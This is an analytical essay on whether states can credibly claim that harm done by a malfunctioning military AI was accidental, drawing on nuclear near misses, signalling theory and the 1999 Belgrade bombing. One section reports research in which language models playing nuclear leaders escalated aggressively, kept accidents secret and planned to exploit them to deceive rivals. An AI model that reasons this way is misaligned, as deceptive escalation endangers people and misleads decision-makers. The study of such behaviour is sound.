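Research on near misses supports the opposite conclusion. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan described mistakes by American military personnel during the Cuban missile crisis that could plausibly have detonated a nuclear weapon or convinced Washington that a Soviet attack had begun. He drew on normal accident theory, which holds that in complex organisations with tightly linked parts, small failures combine in ways nobody foresees, so careful staff cannot prevent every serious accident.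 In 2014 Chatham House, a British research institute, reviewed cases in which nuclear weapons were nearly used and concluded that the world had been lucky. On several occasions an individual prevented disaster, often by disobeying protocol.

Andrew Bennett, a political scientist, counts thirteen close calls in which a nuclear weapon might have gone off by accident or without authorization. He warns that the list is biased and incomplete because governments keep many records secret. The lack of an explosion in these thirteen cases is weaker evidence that the safeguards work than it seems, because even if each event had carried a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear explosion, there would have been about a one in four chance that all thirteen ended harmlessly.

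The two literatures conflict less than they appear to, because Trachtenberg studies what caused wars that happened, while Sagan studied how close the world came to one that did not. The absence of any accidental nuclear war so far would be unsurprising whether such wars were almost impossible or merely unlikely. The historians' evidence is most reassuring when leaders have days or weeks to decide, as they did in the summer of 1914, and it applies less to a command post that has only minutes.

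### Pressure to answer

A leader who holds back also has to survive politically. Lin-Greenberg writes that leaders on both sides must restrain themselves without losing face or showing weakness, and recommends arrangements that let each claim some success. This is harder when the public knows about the accident. Hardly anyone in B would notice that some servers had stopped working, so B's government could repair them and say nothing. If A's system had instead sunk a ferry, reporters across B would be asking what the government planned to do. An accident with an AI system in a military network may therefore be easier to forgive than one that kills people in public, even though the first is much more dangerous.

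Even if B's leaders fully believe A about this event, they may also worry about the precedent. If they forgive everything that A calls an accident, A could probe B's networks whenever it liked and apologise afterwards.

But B can deal with that problem without a counterattack, by demanding compensation for the damage whatever the cause or by insisting that A disconnect the program from outside networks. Suppose a probe disguised as an accident is worth 5 to A, and B always charges 10 for the damage. A then loses 5 on every fake accident. It also loses 10 on every real one, which gives it a reason it otherwise lacks to run the tests that would protect B's radars. But A may refuse to pay, and B would then have to choose again between letting the matter go and doing something riskier.

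### Risk as a threat

A may not want B to feel safe, although the discussion so far has assumed that it does. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling asked how a state could use nuclear weapons to get its way over something that was not worth a nuclear war. A threat to start the war is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. But a state can believably threaten to let a crisis continue, with forces on alert and everyone short of sleep, which might lead to a war that nobody chose.

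Suppose A and B are also quarrelling over an island. Each can give it up, for a payoff of zero, or hold out. A state that holds out runs a probability p of nuclear war, which would cost it c, and otherwise wins an island that it values at v. Holding out is worthwhile as long as

(1 − p)v > pc, or p < v / (v + c).

If B values the island at 10 and would lose 990 in a war, it will tolerate a risk of war of up to 1 per cent. If A values the island at 20 and would lose 980 in a war, it will tolerate up to 2 per cent. At a risk of 1.5 per cent, B gives way and A gets the island.

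Suppose A's program now blinds B's radars. B concludes that A's systems are less reliable than it had thought and raises its estimate of the risk from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent. If A finds the faulty update, repairs it and proves to B that the fault cannot recur, B lowers its estimate and goes back to holding out. A therefore has a motive to apologise for this accident while leaving B unsure whether there will be another. The accident is also better evidence of danger than any speech about unpredictability, because B has just seen it happen.

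This argument has limits. A runs the same risk of war that it imposes on B, and in practice neither side can measure p to within a percentage point. If A seems unable to control its own weapons, it also alarms its allies and gives B a reason to attack those weapons before they malfunction again. Without a wider dispute, A has nothing to gain from B's fear. The fear may also help to end the dispute. A contributor to an H-Diplo/ISSF forum on Trachtenberg's work on 1914 uses Schelling to argue that the danger of a war nobody wants makes states more willing to compromise. An accident could lead A and B to reconsider how much the island matters.

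### The value of waiting

In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, reported incoming American missiles. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors either that an attack had begun or that the system had malfunctioned. He correctly reported a malfunction. The system had shown only five missiles, which seemed to him far too few for the start of a nuclear war.

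Petrov needed a little time to think and the authority to disagree with a machine. A government that can wait half an hour will also learn whether a warning of missile attack was false, because it will see whether any missiles arrive. B could use the same test. If the loss of its radar data was the start of an attack, other signs should soon appear, and each minute without them makes an attack a less likely explanation.

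Waiting is dangerous if the attack is real, since B might lose the weapons it needs to retaliate. If B has only a few dozen launchers on land, its generals will tell its leaders to fire while they can.

The tracking software that worries Shanahan could make this fear worse. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) imagines drones that follow mobile launchers continuously and sensors that track submarines in narrow waters such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, but doubts that either would work well enough for a first strike. An attacker would have to find all the launchers at the same time, pass their positions to its forces and hit them before they moved. Tracking submarines would take advances in batteries and electronics as well as in software. But B's leaders will act on what they believe about A's abilities, and Horowitz expects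 people to overrate a new technology in its early years. B could therefore stop waiting because it fears a tracking system that does not work.

Weapons are also shortening the time leaders have to decide. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify a missile attack and choose a response. Boost-glide missiles, which use AI to manoeuvre around sensors, could cut this to less than ten minutes. Leaders under such pressure tend to fix on the first idea anyone proposes. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, Kennedy's advisers suggested many of their most dangerous options in the first few days and had time to discard them.

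Horowitz notes that AI could also give leaders back some of this time to think by recognising a launch sooner. They would benefit only if they trusted the software, and he expects trust to lag behind performance after the first well-publicised failures. Leaders could then fail to use a good warning system in a crisis where it would have exposed a false alarm.

### Responses that do not wait

All of this assumes that people decide what happens next, which may not hold if B has its own cyber defence program with the same authority to act as A's. When A's program floods the radar servers, B's program could trace the traffic and shut down several of A's military networks. A's program could then treat this as a second intrusion and widen its response. The two programs could retaliate against each other dozens of times before anyone in either capital used a hotline. The ministers could still agree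 to stop, but they would be forgiving far more damage than the original fault caused, and each side would have records of repeated attacks by the other.

Nobody knows how two military AI systems would behave against each other. Governments hide their best systems, so, according to AI Frontiers, the first such encounter will probably happen in a real confrontation.

Fast conventional forces could also push governments towards automating nuclear decisions. Horowitz describes the fear of losing a conventional war before leaders can make a considered choice about nuclear weapons. A government with that fear might adopt launch on warning, or authorise commanders in advance to fire if they lose contact with their leaders (pre-delegation). The Soviet Perimetr system was a step towards such automation. Horowitz writes that, in most accounts, it would pass launch authority to local commanders if it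 detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not answer. Scholars still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

Such a system could also make waiting easier. A leader who is confident that his country will retaliate even if he is killed has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. But the system would be disastrous if it wrongly detected an attack when communications had failed for another reason, such as a rival's faulty program.

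AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch. Leaders do not give up decisions this important, voters would punish any who tried, and a US law for fiscal 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop.

 

That argument is persuasive about launch orders, but A's program would never have given one. An officer who would refuse to automate a launch might willingly automate the defence of a computer network, because intruders move in seconds and nobody expects a network fault to end in nuclear war.

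### Which states are most tempted to automate?

Horowitz argues that the more confident a nuclear-armed state is in its second strike, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. If it is sure it can retaliate, it gains little by saving a few minutes and has no reason to rely on a machine that might fail. But a state that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first hour gains much more from speed, and may accept the extra risk of error. He names North Korea and Pakistan as states that might be tempted to do so, and says the evidence to settle the question does not exist yet. The public record on four states supports his argument only modestly.

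Russia fits this theory poorly. It has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, so it should be among the states least interested in risky automation. Yet it is developing the Poseidon underwater drone, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. By contrast, an American general said in 2016, when the United States was developing its B-21 bomber, that he wanted a person on board. Horowitz explains the difference by Russia's view that its conventional forces are weaker than America's, which could lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because conventional weakness can then explain cases that confidence in a second strike does not. Perimetr suggests another explanation, which is that Soviet leaders could have been confident that many missiles would survive an attack while doubting that anyone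 would be left to order their use.

Pakistan fits the description of a vulnerable state, but there is no public evidence that it has automated any part of its nuclear forces. Pakistan reveals so little about those forces that the lack of evidence is almost no reason to conclude that it hasn't.

Horowitz does not discuss India, and applying his reasoning to it gives a mixed result. India's arsenal is small enough for better tracking to threaten it, so automation should be attractive. But India stores its warheads apart from their launchers, so faster warning would not help it fire much sooner. The AI it reportedly used against Pakistan in 2025 was for conventional targeting. A state's everyday nuclear posture may affect its decision to automate as much as its confidence in its arsenal does.

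A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions, although China's smaller arsenal should have tempted it to use AI for them. China has about 600 warheads to America's 3,700, according to AI Frontiers, and had far fewer until recently. It may be confident that enough of its growing arsenal would survive an attack, as Horowitz's theory requires, or its leaders may simply want to keep the decision for themselves. An American breakthrough in finding submarines could change China's policy if the reason is confidence, but should not if the reason is control.

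Horowitz and AI Frontiers also disagree about autocrats. Horowitz thinks they may welcome automation because they distrust their own soldiers, who might disobey an order to launch. AI Frontiers argues that autocrats are the least likely to hand over a decision. Both could be right if an autocrat kept the decision and let machines carry it out. That would prevent some unauthorised launches, but it would also remove officers who might question a false alarm, as Petrov did.

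### Crises played by people and by language models

No government is publicly known to have had to decide how to respond to a nuclear rival's malfunctioning AI, so researchers have used games to study the question.

For a study that drew on specialists in nuclear command, AI and conflict, Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023, *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*) ran a tabletop exercise for the US State Department on adding AI to nuclear command and control. The players had more confidence in advice from people than in advice from machines. Wehsener and colleagues did not quantify the difference and were unsure whether greater familiarity with AI would remove it. The exercise is now almost four years old. The American analyst who turned a chatbot's false claim about a Chinese ship into an intelligence report in 2026 trusted a machine too much.

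Distrust of machines would help Petrov's successors question a false alarm, but it could also lead B's leaders to dismiss a correct assessment that A's program had malfunctioned. A related danger described in the study is that attackers could poison the data a warning system relies on, leaving leaders either paralysed or more inclined to use their weapons before they lose them.

Other researchers have had language models, now long out of date, play the governments. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simple simulated conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues gave a US-China crisis scenario to models and to national security experts, and found that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to the scenario's wording.

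Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, built accidents into a game between the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the rival's move, announced an intended action and then chose their actual one. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war, and neither saw the other's choice until both had moved.

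Whenever a model chose nuclear signalling or anything more severe, the game might push its move one to three steps further up the list. The chance was 5, 10 or 15 per cent, depending on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. The rival saw the move, but only the model that made it knew it was an accident. That model could tell its rival in a public statement or keep quiet.

About 86 per cent of the games included at least one accident. Both times that GPT-5.2 reached full-scale nuclear war, an accident had escalated the action it chose. In one game it had chosen a final nuclear warning, and in the other a campaign of several tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets.

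Some models looked for ways to benefit from their accidents. GPT-5.2 reasoned that one had opened "a 'madman' window", because its rival might now think it willing to escalate unpredictably. Gemini planned to use the same impression to secure its territorial gains, and Claude thought that an accident its rival took as deliberate could provide cover for a nuclear threat. Schelling's theory implies that A has this incentive. In another game, Claude worried that an accident had revealed its reluctance to escalate deliberately.

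Restraint did badly in the games without a deadline. GPT-5.2 usually announced moderate moves and kept to them, and it lost all four of its games against the other models, which had learned that they could safely escalate further. With a deadline, it won six of eight games, and the median of its highest escalation level in each game rose from moving tactical nuclear weapons forward to somewhere between threatening cities and issuing a final warning. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. The deadlines limited the number of turns remaining, which is a different pressure from having ten minutes to interpret a radar screen.

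The rules explain some of this aggression. The model that made the more escalatory move generally gained territory, and a model could win by gaining enough of it. No model chose one of the eight concessions on the list, but a concession would usually have meant losing territory. In one scenario, the players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. The game also kept a lasting record of nuclear moves that went far beyond what a model had announced, so an accident could count as a broken promise. A model could admit to an accident only in words, without sending logs or inviting inspectors, so the game is a poor test of whether an honest government could persuade a rival that an accident was real.

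AI Frontiers objects that studies like this one put AI in a role it will not have. Payne agrees that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and is more interested in their use as advisers and as tools for exploring crises. The adviser role is realistic enough, since an official in B could easily ask a model what A's behaviour means. A model that too readily interprets actions as strategic could persuade B to abandon a correct belief that the incident was an accident.

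The results are much weaker evidence about how governments would behave. A model has no voters and no family in the target area. It was also trained on a great deal of Cold War strategy, so when it reasons like Schelling, that is not independent evidence that leaders do. With only 21 games, the win rates could change considerably in a second tournament, and newer models have since replaced all three models tested.

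According to CISAC's *Inadvertent War in Europe*, Stanford researchers ran a crisis simulation in 1984 with the more modest aim of understanding how an unintended war might happen, rather than predicting whether it would. Payne's games are useful by that standard. They produced a move that A's advisers could also think of, which is to let B keep believing the accident was deliberate.

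## Why a claim of accident has to be believed

If A rejects that advice and wants B to know the truth, its ministers will call B's government and say that the program malfunctioned. B's ministers then have to decide how much to trust that statement.

Chris Meserole, an AI policy researcher, raised this problem in *Risk and regulation of artificial intelligence in nuclear command*, a 2023 conversation with Dean and Toner. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), he said that de-escalation would be exceedingly difficult if a military AI system caused an accident and the victim mistook it for aggression. He also argued that governments need diplomatic channels, which help them cooperate even when they trust each other very little.

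Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, appear to add the next step in the argument themselves. Governments normally clear up a misunderstanding by reviewing the evidence until they agree on what happened. But AI systems fail unpredictably, especially in conditions unlike those they were trained for, and their owners often cannot explain a failure or guarantee that it won't recur.

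With the unstated steps filled in, the argument goes like this:

1. B's response depends on what it thinks A intended.
2. If A had attacked on purpose, it would also say that it was an accident.
3. A's word therefore cannot settle which it was.
4. So B will stand down only if A offers something more convincing than its word.

The conclusion is too strong. A statement that doesn't prove the event was an accident can still change B's estimate of whether it was, and B may have reasons to stand down while it is still unsure.

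### False claims of accident

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and a liar could make it as easily. "Our program malfunctioned" comes close to cheap talk, and governments have told lies of this kind. In May 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane deep inside the Soviet Union. The US government assumed that the pilot was dead and announced that a weather research plane had gone missing after its pilot reported trouble with his oxygen. Two days later Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, revealed that the pilot was alive and in Soviet custody. A summit in Paris collapsed later that month.

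The U-2 cover story described a plausible technical fault, and the officials who invented it thought that nobody could check it. B would worry that A had likewise invented a software fault that B could not check. The case also suggests that lying carries some risk, because a detailed lie gives the other side something to disprove. B could therefore press A for details at once. But an honest A may have few details in the first hours, and some of those may be wrong, so vagueness and even errors are weak evidence of lying.

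Not every attacker claims an accident, either. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) distinguishes between reassurance, in which a state tries to show that its goals are compatible with its rival's, and coercive bargaining, in which it tries to look more determined to fight than it may really be. If A blinded the radars to make B give up the disputed island, it would probably want B to know that the attack was deliberate. A claim of accident is therefore somewhat more likely to come from an honest government than from an attacker.

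A government that has had a real accident might also say nothing about it. In the games that Payne ran between language models, no model told its rival that an accident had been unintended, and the rivals read the accidents as deliberate. The games therefore don't show whether such a message would have worked. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticizes the rule that accidents could only escalate the conflict and could happen only after play had reached nuclear levels. By then a rival had good reason to assume hostile intent, so the result may not apply to an accident in calmer times.

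### Signals a liar could not afford

A costly signal is an act that an honest party would be willing to take but a deceiver would not, because the deceiver would lose too much by it. The name is slightly misleading because, as Yoder stresses, it is a would-be deceiver who has to lose by sending the signal, and an honest state would ideally lose nothing. Four things A might do after the accident differ considerably by this standard.

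A could shut down every copy of the program, not just the one that went wrong. An honest A would lose some protection for its networks, though it might want to shut the program down anyway until engineers had found the fault. If A were preparing a larger attack, it would be giving up a weapon just when it needed it.

Admitting inspectors would expose some of A's secrets whether or not A is honest, but if A is lying, the inspectors might also find the order to attack. Inspection is therefore probably the most informative of the four, provided that A cannot tamper with the evidence beforehand.

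Punishing officers is harder to judge as evidence of an accident. If A is honest, it would discipline people who had skipped tests or ignored warnings. A government that was lying would have to punish people for obeying orders, and they might reveal those orders. But a government can announce a harsh sentence and quietly shorten it.

Compensation is weak evidence that the event was an accident. The payment costs A the same whether it was an accident or an attack, and if an attack was worth more to A than the payment, A would still pay. B would learn that A wants to settle the matter, which is useful, but not much about what A had intended.

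In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon divided costly signals into sunk costs, which the sender pays at the outset whatever happens, and tied hands, where the sender pays only if it breaks its word. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, points out that these differ in two respects, when the cost falls and whether it depends on the sender's later conduct. That leaves room for two more kinds, installment costs and reducible costs. Applied to A, they might look like this:

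| | A pays whatever it does later | What A pays depends on what it does later |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays now** | Sunk cost: A compensates B | Reducible cost: A deposits a large sum with a neutral bank and recovers it after a year without another intrusion |
| **A pays later** | Installment cost: A commits itself to funding a joint inspection office for ten years | Tied hands: A publicly promises never to touch B's warning network again |

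Quek then tested how convincing people found each kind of signal. For sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands, only a high cost made a signal more credible than one with no cost. Reducible costs helped even when they were low. If this holds for accidents, a token payment to B would be wasted, and A would do better with a modest deposit that it could lose. But Quek's theory is mainly about threats, and people in an experiment may respond differently from ministers looking at a dark radar screen.

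Most of the AI examples in the literature are steps a government must take in advance. In a 2023 brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner list public commitments to test models, facilities for testing them, long-term verification and investment in models whose workings people can interpret. A could not build a test facility after the radars went dark, but it could point to one it had built years earlier. That would at least make its claim of a rare malfunction more plausible than the same claim from a government known to skip tests.

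### Why honest states hold back

Yoder argues that reassuring a rival is generally harder than threatening one. A leader who intends to fight can safely stake his reputation on a public threat, because he will never have to back down, but a leader who promises restraint has no equally good way to commit himself. Publics tend to punish leaders more for making concessions than for being tough. Some experiments find that a leader loses less support for breaking an assurance to a rival than for breaking a threat, while others find that he loses none. A's public promise to leave B's warning network alone would therefore constrain A only weakly.

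A state that restrains its military to reassure one rival also becomes weaker against all the others. If A shuts down its cyber defences, criminals and other governments can get into its networks too. A might therefore reasonably refuse even if its claim of accident were true, so its rival could not infer from a refusal that A was lying.

In the spring of 2026, a chatbot error almost led American troops to board a Chinese ship. Had they boarded, the best evidence of an honest mistake would have been what the analyst typed into the chatbot, which included secret signals intelligence. Showing it to Beijing might have revealed how the United States spies on Chinese shipping. Shen Yi of Fudan University, quoted in Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, says that cooperation on AI safety need not involve sharing core algorithms, military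 models or sensitive data. That is reasonable for setting up a hotline, but it is hard to see how Washington could have proved this mistake without sharing any sensitive data.

Rapid progress in AI may make reassurance harder still. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It identifies two difficulties. First, an aggressive government could behave well until AI has made its country far stronger, because sacrifices that look large today may be trivial to it by then. Second, a government's intentions can change, because new leaders take over or the current ones become more ambitious.

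A's task is easier than this, because it only has to explain one event, not vouch for its conduct over decades. But the worry about change also applies to software. If A's engineers update the program a month after the inspectors leave, B knows much less about the new version than about the one it inspected.

### How much should B believe?

To see how these signals affect B's suspicion, suppose that before A has said anything, B thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the attack on its radars was deliberate. Out of 1,000 such crises, 400 would be deliberate attacks and 600 would be accidents.

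Now A issues a bare denial. Suppose that governments do this after 95 per cent of accidents, and after 60 per cent of attacks. B would hear a denial in 570 of the accidents and 240 of the attacks. Of the 810 denials, 240 are false, so B should now put the chance of an attack at 240/810, or about 30 per cent. This is an application of Bayes' rule. If P is B's initial estimate that it was an attack, a is the chance of seeing the signal after an attack and b is the chance of seeing it after an accident, then B's new estimate is

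aP / (aP + b(1 − P)).

Suppose instead that A grounds every copy of the program and opens it to inspection. Honest governments do this half the time, because it costs them secrets and protection, and attackers do it only 2 per cent of the time. All of these rates are invented, but the pattern they produce is informative:

| What B sees | Chance after an accident | Chance after an attack | B's estimate that it was an attack |
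|---|---|---|---|
| **Crisis, 40% at the start** | | | |
| A issues a bare denial | 95% | 60% | 30% |
| A grounds its systems and admits inspectors | 50% | 2% | 3% |
| A could do this but doesn't | 50% | 98% | 57% |
| **Same crisis, but competition makes honest states secretive** | | | |
| A grounds its systems and admits inspectors | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| A could do this but doesn't | 90% | 98% | 42% |
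| **Peacetime, 5% at the start** | | | |
| A issues a bare denial | 95% | 60% | 3% |

The first row covers a denial that A has no way of proving. If B knows that A could admit inspectors, a denial without an inspection is much less reassuring. Suppose that every government that admits inspectors also denies the attack. Denials without inspection would then follow 45 per cent of accidents and 58 per cent of attacks, and B's estimate of the chance that it was attacked would rise to about 46 per cent, higher than before A spoke. Being able to prove its claim therefore helps an honest government that does so, but leaves one that doesn't worse off than if proof were impossible.

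If competition leads honest states to admit inspectors only 10 per cent of the time, B can infer little from A's refusal, and its suspicion barely moves from 40 per cent. That makes secrecy safer for A. But B now gets proof after only one accident in ten, instead of one in two, and the proof is weaker. In 1,000 crises, 8 attackers still bluff their way through an inspection, while the number of honest governments that admit inspectors falls from 300 to 60. This assumes that competition doesn't also deter the bluffers. If it reduced their number in the same proportion, proof would be rarer but as convincing as before.

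Relations between the two governments just before the accident can matter more than anything A does afterwards. A bare denial in peacetime leaves B about as confident as a full inspection does in a crisis. Even if A refused an inspection in peacetime, B's suspicion would rise only from 5 to about 9 per cent.

The least reliable figure in the example is the 2 per cent chance that an attacker would risk an inspection. If attackers could doctor the evidence well enough to raise that to 20 per cent, B would still put the chance of an attack at 21 per cent after an inspection. Whether they could depends largely on how hard a machine's logs are to forge. Inspections also take days or weeks, so in the first few minutes B would have only A's denial, data from its own sensors and its existing opinion of A.

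### Does B have to believe A?

How much reassurance B needs depends on what it could gain by striking. Suppose, as before, that a strike on A's networks would do B an average of 100 units of harm because of the risk of nuclear war. The strike achieves nothing if the event was an accident, but prevents further harm if it was an attack. B should strike only if the chance that the event was an attack, multiplied by the harm the strike would prevent in that case, is more than 100 units.

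If a strike would prevent 200 units of harm, B should strike only if it is more than 50 per cent sure of an attack. At 40 per cent it would hold back even if A said nothing, although a refusal to admit inspectors could lead it to strike. If the strike would prevent 300 units, the threshold is 33 per cent, and a denial alone is just enough to stop B. But if B fears losing part of its nuclear force and the strike would prevent 2,000 units, the threshold falls to 5 per cent. In the crisis, only an inspection would bring B's confidence below that level, and in the competitive version even an inspection would not.

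Patell and Guest make a similar argument about the fear that the United States will use AI to dominate its rivals. They argue that those rivals may not need complete reassurance, only enough to keep them from starting a preventive war. Likewise, B can stand down even if it thinks A is fairly likely to be lying.

B may also care more about what A will do next than about what A has already done. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the researcher Christopher LaRoche, writing about the new US-China channel for AI incidents, said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack "was not underway". A could relieve much of that worry by stopping the traffic so that B's radar data returned. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that makes a feared action difficult or impossible. Physically disconnecting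 A's program from outside networks, in a way B could confirm, would be a small example, and it would work even if B never accepted A's account of the accident.

AI also makes it more likely that B will fully believe nobody ordered the attack and still feel no safer, because a program that did something nobody understands could do it again within the hour. B might even prefer to hear that a minister had ordered the attack and then cancelled it, since a minister can at least promise not to order another.

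Sometimes B only needs to pretend to believe A's explanation. Its ministers could accept it in public while doubting it in private, because an accident lets them hold back without looking weak. A's story would then have to convince B's journalists more than its intelligence officers. B could also claim to disbelieve an explanation it privately accepts in order to get a larger payment. A government's public statements are therefore poor evidence of what it believes.

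The historical record also suggests that states can avoid war even when a claim of accident is not believed. China rejected the American explanation for the bombing of its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and the two countries did not go to war. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) notes that there is no known case of an accidental war, and there would probably be at least one if disbelief usually led to war. Like the historians' evidence, this is less reassuring when leaders have only minutes to decide.

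Even if B believes that the program malfunctioned, it might still punish A for connecting it to outside networks without proper tests, perhaps with sanctions or a limited cyber attack meant to make A more careful. But a government that wants better testing has less reason to retaliate quickly and severely than one that expects a missile attack, so believing A would probably make B's response milder even where it did not prevent one.

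Being believed therefore helps A, though how much varies greatly. It comes closest to being necessary when B already expected an attack, the damage affects B's nuclear warning system, and B fears losing its weapons if it waits. A would then need to prove its innocence within minutes, and no inspection could be completed that quickly.

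## How accident claims were received in past incidents

At least five times between 1999 and 2025, governments had to judge whether harm from a foreign weapon or aircraft was deliberate. AI caused none of these incidents, but the Center for a New American Security's *Time to Act* (2023) describes two of them as close calls of a kind that military AI might make more common: an Indian missile that landed in Pakistan and a missile that killed two people in Poland.

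### Belgrade, 1999

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring about 20 others. According to a Chinese Foreign Ministry timeline, President Clinton called the bombing a tragic mistake the next day and wrote to China's president, Jiang Zemin, on 9 May. The Pentagon's *Cohen Briefing on Chinese Embassy Bombing* records that the US defence secretary, William Cohen, blamed an outdated map on 10 May.

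That explanation came quickly but was too simple. In June Clinton sent a senior diplomat, Thomas Pickering, to Beijing with a fuller one. In the text published as *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999), Pickering conceded that some early American statements had been "confused and contradictory" and that the map was only part of the cause. He described three failures.

The first error was in locating the target. The CIA wanted to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency. It knew the street address but not the coordinates, so an intelligence officer estimated the position by comparing house numbers on parallel streets. Soldiers use this method to find their way on land, but it works only if houses on parallel streets are numbered in the same way. These were not, and the officer picked a building about 300 metres from the right one.

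Analysts then checked the building against databases of places that American forces were not allowed to bomb. The embassy had moved across the city a few years earlier, but all the databases still had it at the old address. Their compilers had not worked independently, so the outdated entry had spread from one database to the others.

Reviewers in Europe and at the Pentagon considered the target's military value and the risk to its neighbours, but none questioned its location. Some American officials knew where the new embassy was, but nobody asked them. One intelligence officer suspected that the building was the wrong one, though he did not know it was an embassy. After missed phone calls and a lack of follow-up, he was still checking when the building was bombed.

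Pickering brought maps and satellite photographs to support this account. He also argued that the United States had no motive, because it needed China's help at the United Nations to end the war and the bombing made that help harder to get. Chinese officials could assess this argument without trusting any American document.

China rejected the whole American account of the embassy bombing. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing* called it "anything but convincing", and The Independent reported that state television broadcast a 15-minute rebuttal. The ministry's *Spokesman on the Briefing by the US on its review results* (2000) said that American maps clearly marked the embassy and that it looked totally different from the intended target. The ministry also found it hard to believe that several people had neglected their duties and that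 every level of review had then missed the mistake.

The strength of that last objection depends on whether the safeguards were independent. Suppose each of three checks misses an error one time in 20. If the checks are independent, all three miss it only once in 8,000 cases, and a deliberate attack begins to seem the better explanation. If all three rely on the same wrong address, they miss it together once in 20. Pickering described the databases as failing together in this way, which makes his account more plausible than it sounded in Beijing. A government whose AI system got past several checks might have to make the same argument, particularly if the checks were copies of one model.

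Pickering was less persuasive in ruling out rogue officials. He said that nobody could have conspired to cause errors in three separate areas, some dating back to 1997. But a conspirator would not have needed to cause them all, because he could have chosen the building on purpose and relied on the outdated databases not to flag it.

In November 1999 the British newspaper The Observer alleged that the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was deliberate, because a Serb paramilitary leader was using the embassy to send messages to his forces. American and British officials denied it. War on the Rocks' *Bombs over Belgrade*, which reviews the competing explanations, reports that the embassy was the only target in the air campaign that the CIA selected. The CIA's role looks suspicious, but it is also consistent with an accident, since an agency with little practice at choosing targets is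 more likely to get one wrong.

China had demanded a public apology, a thorough investigation, a detailed published report and severe punishment for those responsible. The United States largely met the first three demands. In April 2000 it also reported that the CIA had punished the officials involved, firing one. China put the number of officials punished at eight, while the Associated Press' *China Still Unappeased on Embassy Bombing* (2000) put it at seven. Washington paid $4.5 million for the dead and injured and agreed to pay $28 million for the building. China agreed to pay $2.87 million for damage that protesters had done to American diplomatic property. China's public position did not change. Robert Manning of the Council on Foreign Relations told the Los Angeles Times (2000) that Americans could "stand on our heads" without being believed.

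As costly signals, the payments and punishments were weak, because the United States could have afforded them just as easily after a deliberate attack.

It is less clear what China's leaders thought in private. Kania (2025), in *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, writes that Beijing believed the bombing was deliberate. An analyst quoted in the South China Morning Post's *China sends 'message to Nato' with Xi's visit to Belgrade embassy bombing* thinks China's leaders held back because they reluctantly accepted that it was probably an error. American specialists were already divided at a June 1999 meeting summarised in the National Intelligence Council's *Recent Chinese Leadership Priorities and Their Implications for the United States* (1999). Some thought the refusal reflected real frustration and debate among the leaders. Others thought it was a tactic to calm an angry public while protecting the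 useful parts of the relationship. If the second group was right, Belgrade is poor evidence of how a government behaves when it truly disbelieves an accident claim.

China responded by suspending high-level military exchanges and talks on human rights, postponing talks on arms control, and publicly supporting the protests. Several of the specialists thought it would go no further because its leaders cared most about economic growth and stability at home, and needed cooperative relations with the United States for both.

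China's leaders also had few ways to hurt the United States. In *CLM Insights Interview with Fiona S. Cunningham*, the political scientist says that Jiang responded to the bombing by telling the armed forces to search urgently for more leverage. They settled on offensive cyber operations, weapons against satellites and precise conventional missiles. Cunningham argues that such weapons are useful for making threats partly because they create extra ways for a limited war to become nuclear. The crisis ended peacefully, but it probably made later ones more dangerous. That might have happened even if Jiang had believed Clinton that the bombing was an accident, because a country that cannot hit back has reason to worry about accidental bombings too.

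### Hainan, 2001

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The fighter crashed, killing its pilot, Wang Wei. The damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing at a military airfield on Hainan, and China detained its 24 crew members for 11 days.

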